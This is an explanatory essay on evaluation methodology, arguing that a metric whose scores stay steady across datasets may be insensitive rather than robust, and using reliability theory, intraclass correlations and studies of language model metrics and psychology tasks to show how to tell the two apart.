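# When a metric's stability across datasets means insensitivity rather than robustness

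## Two explanations for a score that stays the same

A metric is a rule that turns observations of a system or a person into a score. School exams and depression questionnaires rely on metrics, and researchers who build language models use many of them to grade summaries, translations and answers. People who propose a new metric often try it on several datasets and call it robust if the score barely changes. They may be right, but the score can also barely change because the metric fails to register what it should measure. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Psychologists, medical researchers and computer scientists have developed several ways to get the further evidence needed.

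Suppose a metric grades the quality of a language model's answers from 0 to 1. Its developers get scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85 on four datasets, covering news, medicine, law and cooking, and describe the metric as robust across domains. A second metric that gives any grammatical English text 0.85, plus or minus 0.01 depending on vocabulary, would produce much the same scores on those answers. It would also do so if every answer were replaced with a grammatical falsehood.

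Real metrics can come close to this. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored five language models' answers to 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit, using the forum's own replies as the reference. One of their metrics was BERTScore, which represents the word pieces of two texts as vectors, pairs each piece with its most similar counterpart in the other text, and averages the similarities. The five models scored between 85.3% and 86.6%, which looks like strong agreement with human answers. Krishnappa and colleagues then shuffled the answers so that each one sat under a different question, and the average was still about 84.2%. Pairing the answers with the right questions therefore raised the score by only about one to two and a half points.

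### The basic terms

The construct is the property that a score should reflect, such as answer quality, reasoning ability or anxiety, and nobody observes it directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to distinguish the construct from the task and the metric. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

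Nuisance variation is any difference between datasets or outputs that should not change the score. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) lists work showing that metric scores, or their agreement with human judges, can depend on the choice of reference text, the size of the dataset, a few outliers, the domain and the language. Output format can also matter. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed require a specific format, so a model that reasons well but gets the format wrong can lose marks for reasoning. Which differences count as nuisance depends on the construct. Length, for example, is a nuisance when the construct is accuracy, but it is part of the construct when a metric measures concision.

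Reliability has a narrower meaning in measurement theory than in ordinary speech. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions*, polled specialists in health measurement over four rounds. At one point, 71% of the panel accepted a definition under which a reliable measure gives the same results on separate occasions. The organisers withdrew it because the panel's preferred statistics for reliability capture how well a measure distinguishes between patients. The final definition is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from true differences between patients. A questionnaire that gives everybody 50 points every time would meet the withdrawn definition but not the final one.

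Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles they reviewed offered such evidence.

Two more quantities help to judge whether a difference between scores is large and whether it could be luck. Suppose answers average 0.84 on one dataset and 0.86 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each. The effect size Cohen's d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, here 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average that an unlimited sample would give. For independent answers, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. With 25 answers per dataset, each average has a standard error of 0.01, and a gap of 0.02 could easily be luck. With 2,500 answers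 per dataset, the standard error is 0.001 and luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but the effect size is still 0.4. Krishnappa and colleagues relied on effect sizes because, with 11,528 questions, almost any difference between two models passes a significance test. Only 16% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### Four kinds of metric

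A score can respond to the construct or fail to, and it can respond to nuisance variation or ignore it. That gives four possibilities.

| | Ignores nuisance variation | Responds to nuisance variation |
|---|---|---|
| **Responds to the construct** | Robust | Noisy |
| **Does not respond to the construct** | Insensitive | Confounded |

An essay mark meant to measure the quality of the argument is a noisy metric if it also rises with the neatness of the handwriting, and a confounded one if it measures only the handwriting.

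If the four datasets in the opening example differ in style, length and subject, steady scores are evidence against the right-hand column. They don't rule it out, because answers on medicine might be worse but longer, and a metric that rewards both quality and length could still score them the same as answers on other subjects. Steady scores fit both a robust metric and an insensitive one, so telling those apart requires a case in which the construct itself changed.

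Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, a system that generates metrics from small amounts of human feedback, put a number on each axis. They had a language model make outputs deliberately worse, and defined sensitivity as the share of outputs whose score then fell. They also reworded outputs in ways that should preserve quality, and defined stability as one minus the average absolute change in score:

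Sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1[s_worse < s_original]

Stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ |s_original − s_same|

Their metrics detected between 81.0% and 97.8% of the degradations, depending on the dataset, where random scores would detect half. A metric that gives everything a score of 0.85 has a stability of exactly 1, the best possible value, and a sensitivity of 0. The sensitivity formula uses only the direction of the change, so a drop of 0.0001 counts as much as a drop of 0.3.

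*ReEvalMed* (2025) applies the same split to metrics for medical reports. It measures a metric's average score on reports with a clinically significant error, which should be low, and on reports with a clinically trivial error, which should be high. The metric that gives everything 0.85 would average 0.85 on both, so it would seem good to anyone who looked only at the trivial errors.

Confounding also occurs in practice. In the Reddit study, the precision variant of BERTScore, which measures how well the reference covers the model's answer, seemed to rank the five models better than any other metric, with effect sizes of up to 0.63. But it ranked them nearly in order of average answer length, from the shortest (11.9 words) to the longest (32.8). After Krishnappa and colleagues removed the statistical effect of word count, the largest effect size was 0.09. The same correction barely changed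 another metric, MoverScore, which went from 0.37 to 0.34, so length does not explain everything. BERTScore precision also separated real answers from shuffled ones, with an effect size of about 0.8. It is therefore close to confounded for ranking these five models, but a passable if weak check on whether an answer is related to its question. The cell a metric belongs in depends on the comparison it is used for.

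### Three kinds of stability

"The score is stable" can mean that the level of the score is the same across datasets, that the ranking of systems is the same across datasets, or that a second run on the same material gives the same result. Writers run these together constantly, and any one of them can hold while another fails. Here are invented scores for three systems:

| | System A | System B | System C | Average |
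|---|---|---|---|---|
| News dataset | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| News dataset, second run | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Medical dataset | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Legal dataset | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The repeated run on news reproduces both the average score and the ranking of systems exactly. From news to medicine, the average stays the same but the ranking is reversed. From news to law, the average falls by 0.20 and the ranking stays the same. Reporting only the averages for news and medicine would make the metric look very stable but would not show which system to use.

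Psychologists have long distinguished level from ranking, because people change with age. d’Huart, Seker and colleagues (2023), in *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders*, call them mean-level stability and rank-order stability, and point out that a change in one is independent of a change in the other. *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* followed 244 students for six years. Average extraversion hardly changed (d = 0.04), but the correlation between students' first and last scores was only 0.55, so many students had moved up or down relative to their classmates. Some of that movement will be error in the questionnaire. Average agreeableness rose substantially (d = 0.72), yet its rank order was about as stable as extraversion's, with a correlation of 0.50.

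A benchmark can also agree with others on how systems rank while showing only small gaps between them. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 benchmarks on 11 language models. ARC, a science-question benchmark, ordered the models much as its peer benchmarks did, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, but scored only 0.11 on a measure of how far apart it placed them. AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, agreed less with its peers (0.52) but separated the models more (0.74).

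Stability on a repeated run is the weakest of the three. Any fixed formula has it automatically, even a useless one. When a language model does the scoring, repeatability has to be measured. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) tested whether repeatable ratings are also valid. They had a model read 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation and rate how concerned each author was about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation (the share of variance that comes from differences between submissions rather than between runs) of at least 0.994. The same organisations had stated their concerns in a survey, but the model's ratings correlated with their answers at 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

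Batzdorfer and Santagiustina are cautious about why the model's ratings were nearly unrelated to the attitudes that organisations reported in surveys. An organisation may stress a risk in a public document and rate it lower on a questionnaire, as business associations in particular did, so the model may have read the texts quite accurately. Still, a researcher who wanted the survey attitudes could not have detected the mismatch by checking only that the five runs agreed.

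### Whether the score should have moved

A score that stays the same across datasets can be faulted only if there is reason to think it should have changed. A working thermometer and one stuck at 37°C will both give the correct reading for four healthy people. Taking the temperature of someone with a fever would show which one is stuck.

Health researchers build this condition into their definitions. For Mokkink and colleagues, reliability concerns whether scores stay the same for patients "who have not changed", while responsiveness is the ability to detect change in the construct when it occurs. *Patient-reported outcome measures for patients with meniscal tears*, a review of questionnaires about knee injuries, recommends that studies which repeat a questionnaire check this condition by asking patients whether their knee has got better or worse, instead of assuming it has stayed the same.

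Language model evaluation seldom has a check as convenient as asking patients about their knee. Qian and colleagues point out that if a benchmark shows little difference between a leading model and a much smaller one, the models may have similar abilities, or the benchmark may be unable to distinguish them. Krishnappa and colleagues faced this problem with cosine similarity, a metric that compares one vector for the whole answer with one for the whole reply. It distinguished real answers from shuffled ones very well, with an effect size of about 2, but gave the five models almost identical scores. All five had between 7 and 10 billion parameters and may have been about equally good. Three other language models, used as judges, also found little difference between them. That fits the explanation that the models are close in quality, but the judges could be insensitive to the same differences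 as the metric. Krishnappa and colleagues concede that deciding between the two explanations would require testing models with a known and larger gap in quality.

In the opening example, a steady 0.85 across the four datasets is a failure if expert readers found the answers on medicine much worse than the answers on cooking. If the experts found them equally good, 0.85 is the right score for both, but the metric that gives everything 0.85 would also produce it. The result therefore reveals very little about the metric, and a better test would need to include some bad answers.

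### Why a narrow range is not the problem

The narrowness of the band from 0.84 to 0.86 does not by itself show that the metric is insensitive, because the band's width depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten shrinks the band to 0.084–0.086, but it also shrinks the scatter of individual answers from 0.05 to 0.005, and the standard errors by the same factor. Cohen's d is still 0.4, and the two averages are as easy to tell apart as before. Information is lost only if someone then rounds the scores to two decimal places.

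For example, BERTScore's scores occupy a limited range, as the paper that introduced it, *BERTScore* (2019), acknowledges. The paper offers a rescaled version, which subtracts the average score b of randomly paired sentences and divides by 1 − b. In the Reddit study, rescaling changed the range from 85.3–86.6% to 19.8–26.6%, which is more than five times as wide. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read, but *BERTScore* states that it changes neither the ranking of systems nor the correlation with human judgments.

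How well a benchmark distinguishes systems depends on the gap between their scores relative to the noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Signal and Noise* on the practice of choosing between training datasets by training small models on each, in the hope that the ranking will hold for larger models. For each benchmark, they measured signal, the largest gap between any two models, and noise, the variation in a single model's score over the last few saved versions from its training. They divided both by the average score to remove the units. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the small-model rankings were correct, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither quantity did so alone. Scores on HellaSwag were very steady during training, but the benchmark was still a poor guide because the models' scores were so close together.

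Measures of how well a benchmark separates models can mislead if they ignore noise. Qian and colleagues, for example, multiply the relative spread of scores by a term that counts how many pairs of models differ by more than 0.02. If all the scores were divided by ten, a gap of 0.10 would become 0.01 and no longer count, so the benchmark would look worse at separating models even though only the scale had changed.

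In the Reddit study, two of the models differed by 1.25 points on raw BERTScore, an effect size of 0.53. The full range on cosine similarity was 0.6 points, an effect size of less than 0.1. Both differences look negligible on a 100-point scale, but only the one on cosine similarity is small relative to the spread of the scores. Answer length explained most of the BERTScore gap, and the largest effect size fell to 0.11 after controlling for word count.

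## What reliability theory says about a steady score

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams and questionnaires, has a formula that compares the size of the differences between systems with the size of the noise. It shows how a metric can be very steady across datasets and still be nearly useless for telling systems apart.

### True scores and errors

The theory treats each observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

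X = T + E

A system's true score, T, is the average it would get if someone repeated the measurement endlessly. The error is the difference between T and the score on one occasion. Errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true scores. The name "true score" can mislead, because T may have little to do with the construct the metric is meant to measure. If a metric just counts words, T is the system's average word count.

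Because T and E are unrelated, the variance of X is the sum of their variances, and reliability is therefore

Reliability = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)]

Nobody can observe T, but measuring the same systems twice is enough to estimate this ratio. Call the two scores X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂, with unrelated errors of equal variance. T is all that they share, so their covariance is Var(T). Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single score gives their correlation, which is therefore equal to the reliability. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses the same ratio in terms of the variance between subjects, σ²_b, and the error variance, σ²_e:

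ICC = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_e)

The subjects are usually people, but they can equally be language models.

The insensitive metric in the opening example gave any grammatical text 0.85, plus or minus 0.01 depending on vocabulary. If those small differences are random, every model has the same true score. Var(T) and the reliability are then both 0, even though the scores hardly move. If the metric gave exactly 0.85 every time, the reliability would be 0/0, which is undefined.

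Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, attributes much confusion to the use of "reliability" for both the amount of error and the ratio of true-score variance to total variance. The ratio also depends on who is in the sample. If the error variance is 30, reliability is 200/230 = 0.87 in a group with a true-score variance of 200, but 5/35 = 0.14 in a group with a true-score variance of 5, even though the instrument is equally precise in both. Krajcsi notes that a test can therefore look less reliable among university students than among people of the same age in general, because students are more alike.

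The ratio is still useful for a new instrument, such as a new language model metric, because nobody knows yet whether an error of 0.01 is large. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* explains that researchers in this position usually compare the error with the variation in the population, because the point of measuring is to distinguish between subjects.

### A worked example with two metrics

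When researchers test a metric on several datasets, the scores vary between datasets as well as between models. Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, gives each source of variation its own variance. It writes the score of model m on dataset d as

X_md = μ + M_m + D_d + R_md

Here μ is the overall average, M_m is how far the model's average across all datasets lies above or below μ, and D_d is how much easier or harder the dataset is for every model. The residual R_md mixes random noise with the tendency of some models to do better on some datasets than on others. Separating the two would require running the same model on the same dataset more than once.

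The variances in the first three rows of this table are invented, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Model variance | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| Dataset variance | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Residual variance | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| Standard deviation across datasets | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reliability, one dataset | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Reliability for ranking, one dataset | 0.20 | 0.80 |
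| Reliability for ranking, average of four datasets | 0.50 | 0.94 |

A is five times as steady as B when measured by the standard deviation across datasets, which is the square root of the dataset variance. One model's scores would vary a little more than this, by 0.022 on A and 0.071 on B, because the residual adds to the dataset effect. A developer who wanted to advertise a robust metric would choose A.

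Reliability favours B. If dataset and residual variance both count as error, the reliability of a score from one dataset is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_D + σ²_R)

which is 0.0001/0.0006 = 0.17 for A and 0.0100/0.0150 = 0.67 for B. Five-sixths of the variance in A's scores comes from something other than lasting differences between models. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures*, a study of magnetic brain stimulation in older adults and stroke patients, uses the same formula with days in place of datasets.

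If the aim is only to rank models, and every model takes the same datasets, the dataset variance drops out. A hard dataset lowers all the scores equally and leaves the order alone. Averaging over n datasets also divides the residual variance by n, so the reliability for ranking is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_R / n)

With four datasets, this is 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.50 for A and 0.0100/0.010625 = 0.94 for B. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, calls the variation that can change the ranking relative error. Absolute error also includes shifts that affect every score. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the ICC with each kind of error, because a gap between the two results reveals a systematic shift. On one dataset, B scores 0.80 with relative error and 0.67 with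 absolute error because its datasets are not equally hard.

If all the effects follow normal distributions, these reliabilities determine how often each metric puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. With one dataset, A does so 65% of the time and B 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. With four datasets, the figures are 75% for A and 92% for B. A would need 16 datasets to rank models as reliably as B does with one.

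Real benchmarks show the same reversal. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine language models grade the answers of dozens of systems from 0 to 5, and calculated the smallest difference between two systems that each set of questions could detect. With 30 questions and one judge, this was 0.63 points on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 1.24 points on questions that Anand had selected because systems' scores on them varied widely. MT-Bench was about twice as precise in raw points, but the systems' averages spanned only 1.09 points on it, against 2.63 on the selected questions. As a multiple of the standard deviation between systems, the smallest detectable difference was 2.67 on MT-Bench and 1.77 on the selected questions, so by this measure MT-Bench was less precise. Comparing noise in raw points favours whichever instrument's scores cover less of the scale.

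Large differences between datasets are often harmless. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The benchmark accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, compared with 9% for who had submitted the model and 4% for its architecture. Most of that 43% comes from differences in difficulty, which are easy to correct for. A metric with the same average on all six benchmarks would not necessarily be better, because it might not reflect that some of them are harder.

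Averaging over more datasets removes only the error that varies from one dataset to another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues' *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents, in which a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. On nine benchmarks, the reliability for ranking model-scaffold combinations was between 0.935 and 0.994. For ranking the models themselves, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models did better with one scaffold than with another. Adding tasks cannot remove this source of error. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability for ranking models only from 0.148 to 0.153.

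The same scores can therefore have a reliability of more than 0.9 for one purpose and less than 0.2 for another. When a developer reports an ICC, it helps to know which variation the calculation treated as error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains that an ICC from repeated runs of one language model with one prompt applies only to that model and prompt.

### How low reliability shrinks a real difference

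Reliability also affects how large the difference between two groups appears. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show why several papers are wrong to claim that an unreliable measure is good enough for comparing groups, even if it is bad for comparing individuals.

Their derivation concerns groups that someone has defined without using the measure, such as patients who received a drug and patients who received a placebo. Let δ_true be the gap between the two averages in units of σ_b, the standard deviation of true scores within each group:

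μ₂ − μ₁ = δ_true × σ_b

Random error raises scores as often as it lowers them, so on average it does not change the gap. It does widen the spread of scores within each group, from σ_b to √(σ²_b + σ²_e). Cohen's d divides the gap by that wider spread, so the observed effect size is

δ_observed = δ_true × σ_b / √(σ²_b + σ²_e) = δ_true × √ICC

Suppose two groups of models truly differ by one standard deviation, and the variances in the table hold within each group. If each model gets its own randomly chosen dataset, dataset and residual variance both count as error, and the observed difference shrinks to √0.167 = 0.41 standard deviations on metric A and √0.667 = 0.82 on metric B. If all the models share one dataset, its difficulty cancels out, and the figures rise slightly to 0.45 and 0.89.

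Because of the shrinkage, studies need more models. By the standard formula that Karvelis and Diaconescu use, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.0 requires about 31 models in total with a perfectly reliable metric, 47 with B and 188 with A. Accurate classification requires a larger difference. A diagnostic test that correctly classifies 80% of patients and 80% of healthy people needs an observed difference of at least 1.66, so the true difference would have to be about 2.0 on B and 4.1 on A.

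Karvelis and Diaconescu also ran simulations of groups that researchers create by cutting a continuous measure in two. They generated symptom scores and task scores with a true correlation of 0.7, labelled the 10% of people with the worst symptoms as patients, and varied the amount of error in each measure. In other simulations they split people at the median. Error in the symptom scores now puts some people in the wrong group, which shrinks the difference further. The observed difference was approximately

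δ_observed = δ_true × √(ICC_x × ICC_y)

where x is the task and y is the symptom measure. Unreliability shrinks correlations by the same factor. The approximation worked well for a true correlation of 0.5 and less well for 0.9, because splitting the sample then made the scores within each group far from normal.

Human labels have errors too. If two clinicians' diagnoses have a Cohen's kappa of κ (a measure of agreement beyond chance), the difference is also multiplied by sin(πκ/2). With a kappa of 0.6, that factor is 0.81, and the true difference of 1.0 appears as 0.33 on A and 0.66 on B.

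Krajcsi seems to disagree with all this, arguing that the ICC has no direct effect on comparisons between averages. The two positions are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Suppose two groups of models differ by 0.10 on metric B, and we choose models that are more alike within each group, so that the model variance falls from 0.0100 to 0.0025. The reliability drops from 0.67 to 0.33, yet the observed effect size rises from 0.82 to 1.15, because the gap is still 0.10 but the spread within each group is narrower. Karvelis and Diaconescu's equation gives the same result, because the true difference has doubled in units of σ_b, and 2 × √0.33 = 1.15. This is how some of psychology's most repeatable laboratory effects can have poor reliability. A low ICC is bad for a comparison of groups when it comes from error, but not when it comes from similarity within the groups.

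In these formulas, the true difference is a difference in true scores, not in the construct. If a metric does not respond to quality at all, good and bad groups have the same average true score, and correcting for unreliability cannot recover a difference between them.

### Why the coefficient of variation misleads

Another common index of stability is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Clinical chemistry laboratories often report it to show that a test gives similar results when repeated, according to *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine*. It is attractive because it has no units, so it seems to allow comparisons between any two measures.

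Scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a coefficient of variation of 20%. Adding 1 to every score raises the mean to 1.5 and leaves the standard deviation at 0.1, so the coefficient falls to 6.7%. The metric looks three times as stable, but the gaps between the models haven't changed. The intraclass correlation (ICC) doesn't change either, because adding a constant changes none of the variances.

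Dividing by the mean makes sense only if the zero of the scale is not arbitrary. In *On the use of the coefficient of variation*, Pélabon, Hilde and colleagues (2020) give the example of a parent who is three times as old as a child, though the ratio of their birth years is meaningless. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* explains that blood cholesterol has a suitable scale because 0 means no cholesterol and 6 is twice as much as 3.

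Many language model metrics lack such a zero. In the Reddit study, the range of the five models' raw BERTScores was about 1.5% of its midpoint. Rescaling, which moves the zero, raised that to about 29% without changing the ranking. Someone judging stability by relative variation would therefore call the same metric stable before rescaling and unstable after it.

Accuracy and error rate both have a natural zero, but they give different coefficients of variation for the same results. A model that averages 90% accuracy with a standard deviation of 3 points across datasets has a coefficient of 3.3%. Its error rate averages 10% with the same standard deviation, so the coefficient is 30%. Pélabon and colleagues warn about probabilities for a related reason, which is that the coefficient for a yes-or-no outcome approaches infinity as the probability nears 0 and approaches zero as it nears 1. Accuracy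 on a benchmark that models have nearly solved will therefore tend to look very stable.

Raising every score equally lowers the coefficient of variation. *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* rejects this coefficient as a test of whether a treatment affects some patients more than others, because the ratio of two groups' coefficients also depends on the average benefit. If the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, a treatment that raises the average from 1 to 2 halves the coefficient, even if every patient benefits equally.

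The coefficient of variation can also make a stable measure look unstable. *Reproducibility of adenosine stress cardiovascular magnetic resonance* repeated heart scans and counted the segments of heart muscle with poor blood supply. The control group had almost none, so the mean was close to zero and the coefficient was 76%. Yet the two scans agreed perfectly in 96% of cases.

The coefficient has a more basic problem even on a suitable scale, because it compares variation with the mean and doesn't measure how well a metric separates the models it is meant to help choose between. If A and B both average 0.85, their coefficients across datasets are 1.2% and 5.9%, so A again looks better. A metric that gives everything 0.85 has a coefficient of 0, the best possible value, even though it can't separate any models. Dividing by the mean is harmless in a ratio like the one Heineman and colleagues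 used to compare signal with noise, because both are divided by the same mean, which cancels out.

### Similar systems and stable biases

A low ICC, like a small gap between two models' scores, may mean that the models are similar rather than that the metric is insensitive. Even B would have a low ICC if the models were more similar, without any change to the metric itself. If their true scores on B had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the model variance would be 0.0004, and the reliability on one dataset would fall from 0.67 to 0.07.

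Anand observed this effect when restricting the analysis to ten leading models. The share of variance due to differences between systems fell from 16.6% to 1.9% on the selected questions and from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, another set of chat questions, it fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. So a benchmark's past reliability is a poor guide to how well it separates the models people now want to compare. In their study of agents, Hardy and colleagues advise recalculating reliability whenever the set of models changes. Unsuitable questions can also keep the variance down. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* explains that a question a model gets right 99% of the time provides almost no information about its ability.

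The same dependence makes an ICC easy to inflate. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* points out that researchers can raise it by reducing error or by recruiting people of more varied ages. A benchmark's developers could similarly raise it by adding a few very weak models. Also reporting the error in score units would expose this, because adding weak models should not make the measurement more precise. But the error alone is not enough, since it favours metrics with compressed scores, like A.

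If metrics A and B score the same answers from the same models, and B's scores show large and lasting differences between the models, then A's low reliability can't be due only to the models being alike. Those differences may not be in quality, though, because B might be measuring something else very consistently.

A metric can be highly reliable and still have a stable bias. A word counter, for example, would be extremely reliable on models whose answers consistently differ in length. In Anand's data, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the three public question sets. In reliability theory, that variance counts as signal because it recurs with every judge who prefers longer answers.

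Researchers sometimes overlook this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two language models score the same answers 50 times and reports ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77. It attributes the 55.3% of variance that was between questions to genuine differences in quality. But the calculation shows only that some answers consistently got higher scores than others, which would also happen if the judges consistently rewarded length or confident wording. *How Far Are We?* (2026), which evaluates language models on a mathematical modelling contest, interprets a high ICC among human experts as "supporting the validity" of its evaluation. Agreement matters because experts who contradict each other can't all be right, but experts who share a bias will also agree.

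Anand tested how closely reliability and accuracy are related, using SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated by human experts. Going from 10 summaries per system and one judge to 50 summaries and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts' consensus only from 0.60 to 0.71. Regardless of the number of summaries and judges, the judges' top three systems matched the experts' top three only 23% to 32% of the time, compared with about 19% expected by chance.

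If errors are random, a score's correlation with anything else, including the construct, cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. On one dataset, this limit is 0.41 for A and 0.82 for B. But a metric's correlation with the construct can be well below the limit. Suppose A's model variance of 0.0001 is entirely due to quality, while B's 0.0100 consists of 0.0020 from quality and 0.0080 from an unrelated preference for long answers. B's reliability is still 0.67, but its correlation with quality is √(0.0020/0.0150) = 0.37, slightly below A's 0.41. When models are ranked by their average over four datasets, the correlations are 0.71 for A and 0.43 for B, so the less reliable metric is the better measure of quality.

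## Studies that repeat the measurement

Researchers can't work out reliability from a single set of scores, so they measure the same people or systems again. Several studies have done this with measures that already looked stable, and in some the averages repeated almost exactly but the rankings did not.

### An effect that replicates can still rank people poorly

Some laboratory tasks in psychology produce results that rarely fail to replicate. In the Stroop task, people report the colour in which a word appears, and they take longer when the word names a different colour. The Many Labs 3 project ran the same experiments in several laboratories, and the Stroop effect appeared every time. Because the results of such tasks replicate so reliably, researchers also began using the tasks to compare individuals, for example to relate a person's self-control to their brain structure or genes.

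Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested whether seven of these tasks suit that purpose. They ran three studies, with 50, 62 and 42 undergraduates. Each student did the same tasks in two 90-minute sessions, about three weeks apart and at the same time of day. The first two studies used the same four tasks, and the third used the other three. The ICCs below treat any average shift between sessions as error.

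| Task | Score | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go | Key presses when the student should have held back | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Stroop | Slowing when the word names another colour | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Flanker | Slowing when surrounding arrows point the other way | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Stop-signal | Estimated time needed to cancel a response | 0.36 and 0.49 |
| Posner cueing | Slowing after a misleading cue | 0.70 |
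| SNARC | Slowing when small numbers require the right hand, or large ones the left | 0.22 |
| Navon | Speed advantage for a large letter over the small letters that form it | 0 |

Some tasks have more than one main score, and the ICCs for all the scores ranged from 0 to 0.82. The highest was for extra errors on the Navon task when the large letter conflicted with the small ones. It fell to 0.74 without one student who had an extreme score, and the Posner result fell from 0.70 to 0.56 for the same reason. An impulsivity questionnaire that psychologists designed to compare people had ICCs of 0.70 to 0.91 among the same students.

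The Navon speed advantage is the most extreme case. Hedge and colleagues describe it as highly robust, and its average size was similar in both sessions. But a student with a large advantage in the first session was no more likely than anyone else to have one in the second. With 40 students in the analysis, the confidence interval for the ICC reaches 0.29, so the true value may be low rather than zero.

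The explanation is that differences between people help one statistic and hurt the other. In the ICC, they are in the numerator. In the t statistic, which researchers use to check that an average effect is real, they are in the denominator:

t = average effect / (standard deviation of people's effects / √n)

Suppose 40 people do a task with an average effect of 50 milliseconds, and the error in each person's score has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. If people's true effects have a standard deviation of only 5 milliseconds, t is 20 and the ICC is 0.10. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds, t falls to 9.4 and the ICC rises to 0.80. The task with less variation between people is better for detecting an average effect but worse for comparing individuals.

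Most of these scores are also differences between two response times, which tends to lower the ICC. In the first study, the ICC was 0.74 for flanker trials with matching arrows and 0.66 for trials with conflicting arrows, but only 0.40 for the difference between them. The difference contained less error (15 milliseconds, compared with 24 and 32), but subtraction had removed people's general speed, which accounted for most of the variation between them. If the average shift between sessions was negligible, these figures imply that people's true response times on matching trials had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, while their true flanker effects had a standard deviation of about 12.

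Cosine similarity behaved much the same way in the Reddit study, where it separated real answers from shuffled ones far better than it separated the five models. A large, repeatable effect of shuffling is good evidence that a metric detects whether an answer fits its question, but weak evidence that it can rank models that all answer the question. Hedge and colleagues likewise say that their tasks may still be valid measures and detect large differences between groups.

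### Similar people or a noisy task

A low ICC on the flanker task could mean that people barely differ in their ability to ignore distractions, or that the task measures the differences badly. Running the same task again won't show which is true, but a better-designed task might, by revealing differences that the old one missed.

Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, tried this over five experiments. They cite a survey of similar tasks in which the standard deviation of single-trial noise was typically about eight times that of people's true effects.

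Kucina and colleagues made the distracting information harder to ignore. In the flanker task, for example, they varied the position of the arrows so that people couldn't fix their eyes on the target in advance. On a random third of trials, participants also had to give a second response based on the information they had just tried to ignore. Someone doing the Stroop task might have to respond to the colour and then to the word, so blurring their eyes to avoid reading no longer worked. The researchers also turned the tasks into a video game about finding a hidden enemy. They combined the Stroop task with the Simon task, in which the stimulus can appear on the opposite side of the screen from the correct button, so that people had to overcome two conflicts at once.

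Two of the designs, the flanker and combined Stroop–Simon tasks with second responses, gave reliable estimates of individual differences in fewer than 100 trials. Hedge and colleagues had used 480 matching and conflicting trials per session for each flanker and Stroop score. Versions without the video game were also more reliable than standard tasks, so the game was not essential.

A larger effect doesn't by itself raise the ICC. If a redesign slowed everybody by 100 milliseconds on conflicting trials, the average effect would grow but the differences between people would stay the same. So the new tasks must have increased the differences between people relative to the noise. This makes it hard to blame the older tasks' low ICCs entirely on people being alike.

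Which differences between people the new tasks measure is less clear. The second response requires people to keep several rules in mind, and Kucina and colleagues suggest that this could bring out differences in working memory or attention. They also acknowledge that combining two tasks raises the question of which kind of interference the score reflects. The redesigned tasks may therefore measure the original ability more precisely, or they may be a precise measure of a somewhat different ability.

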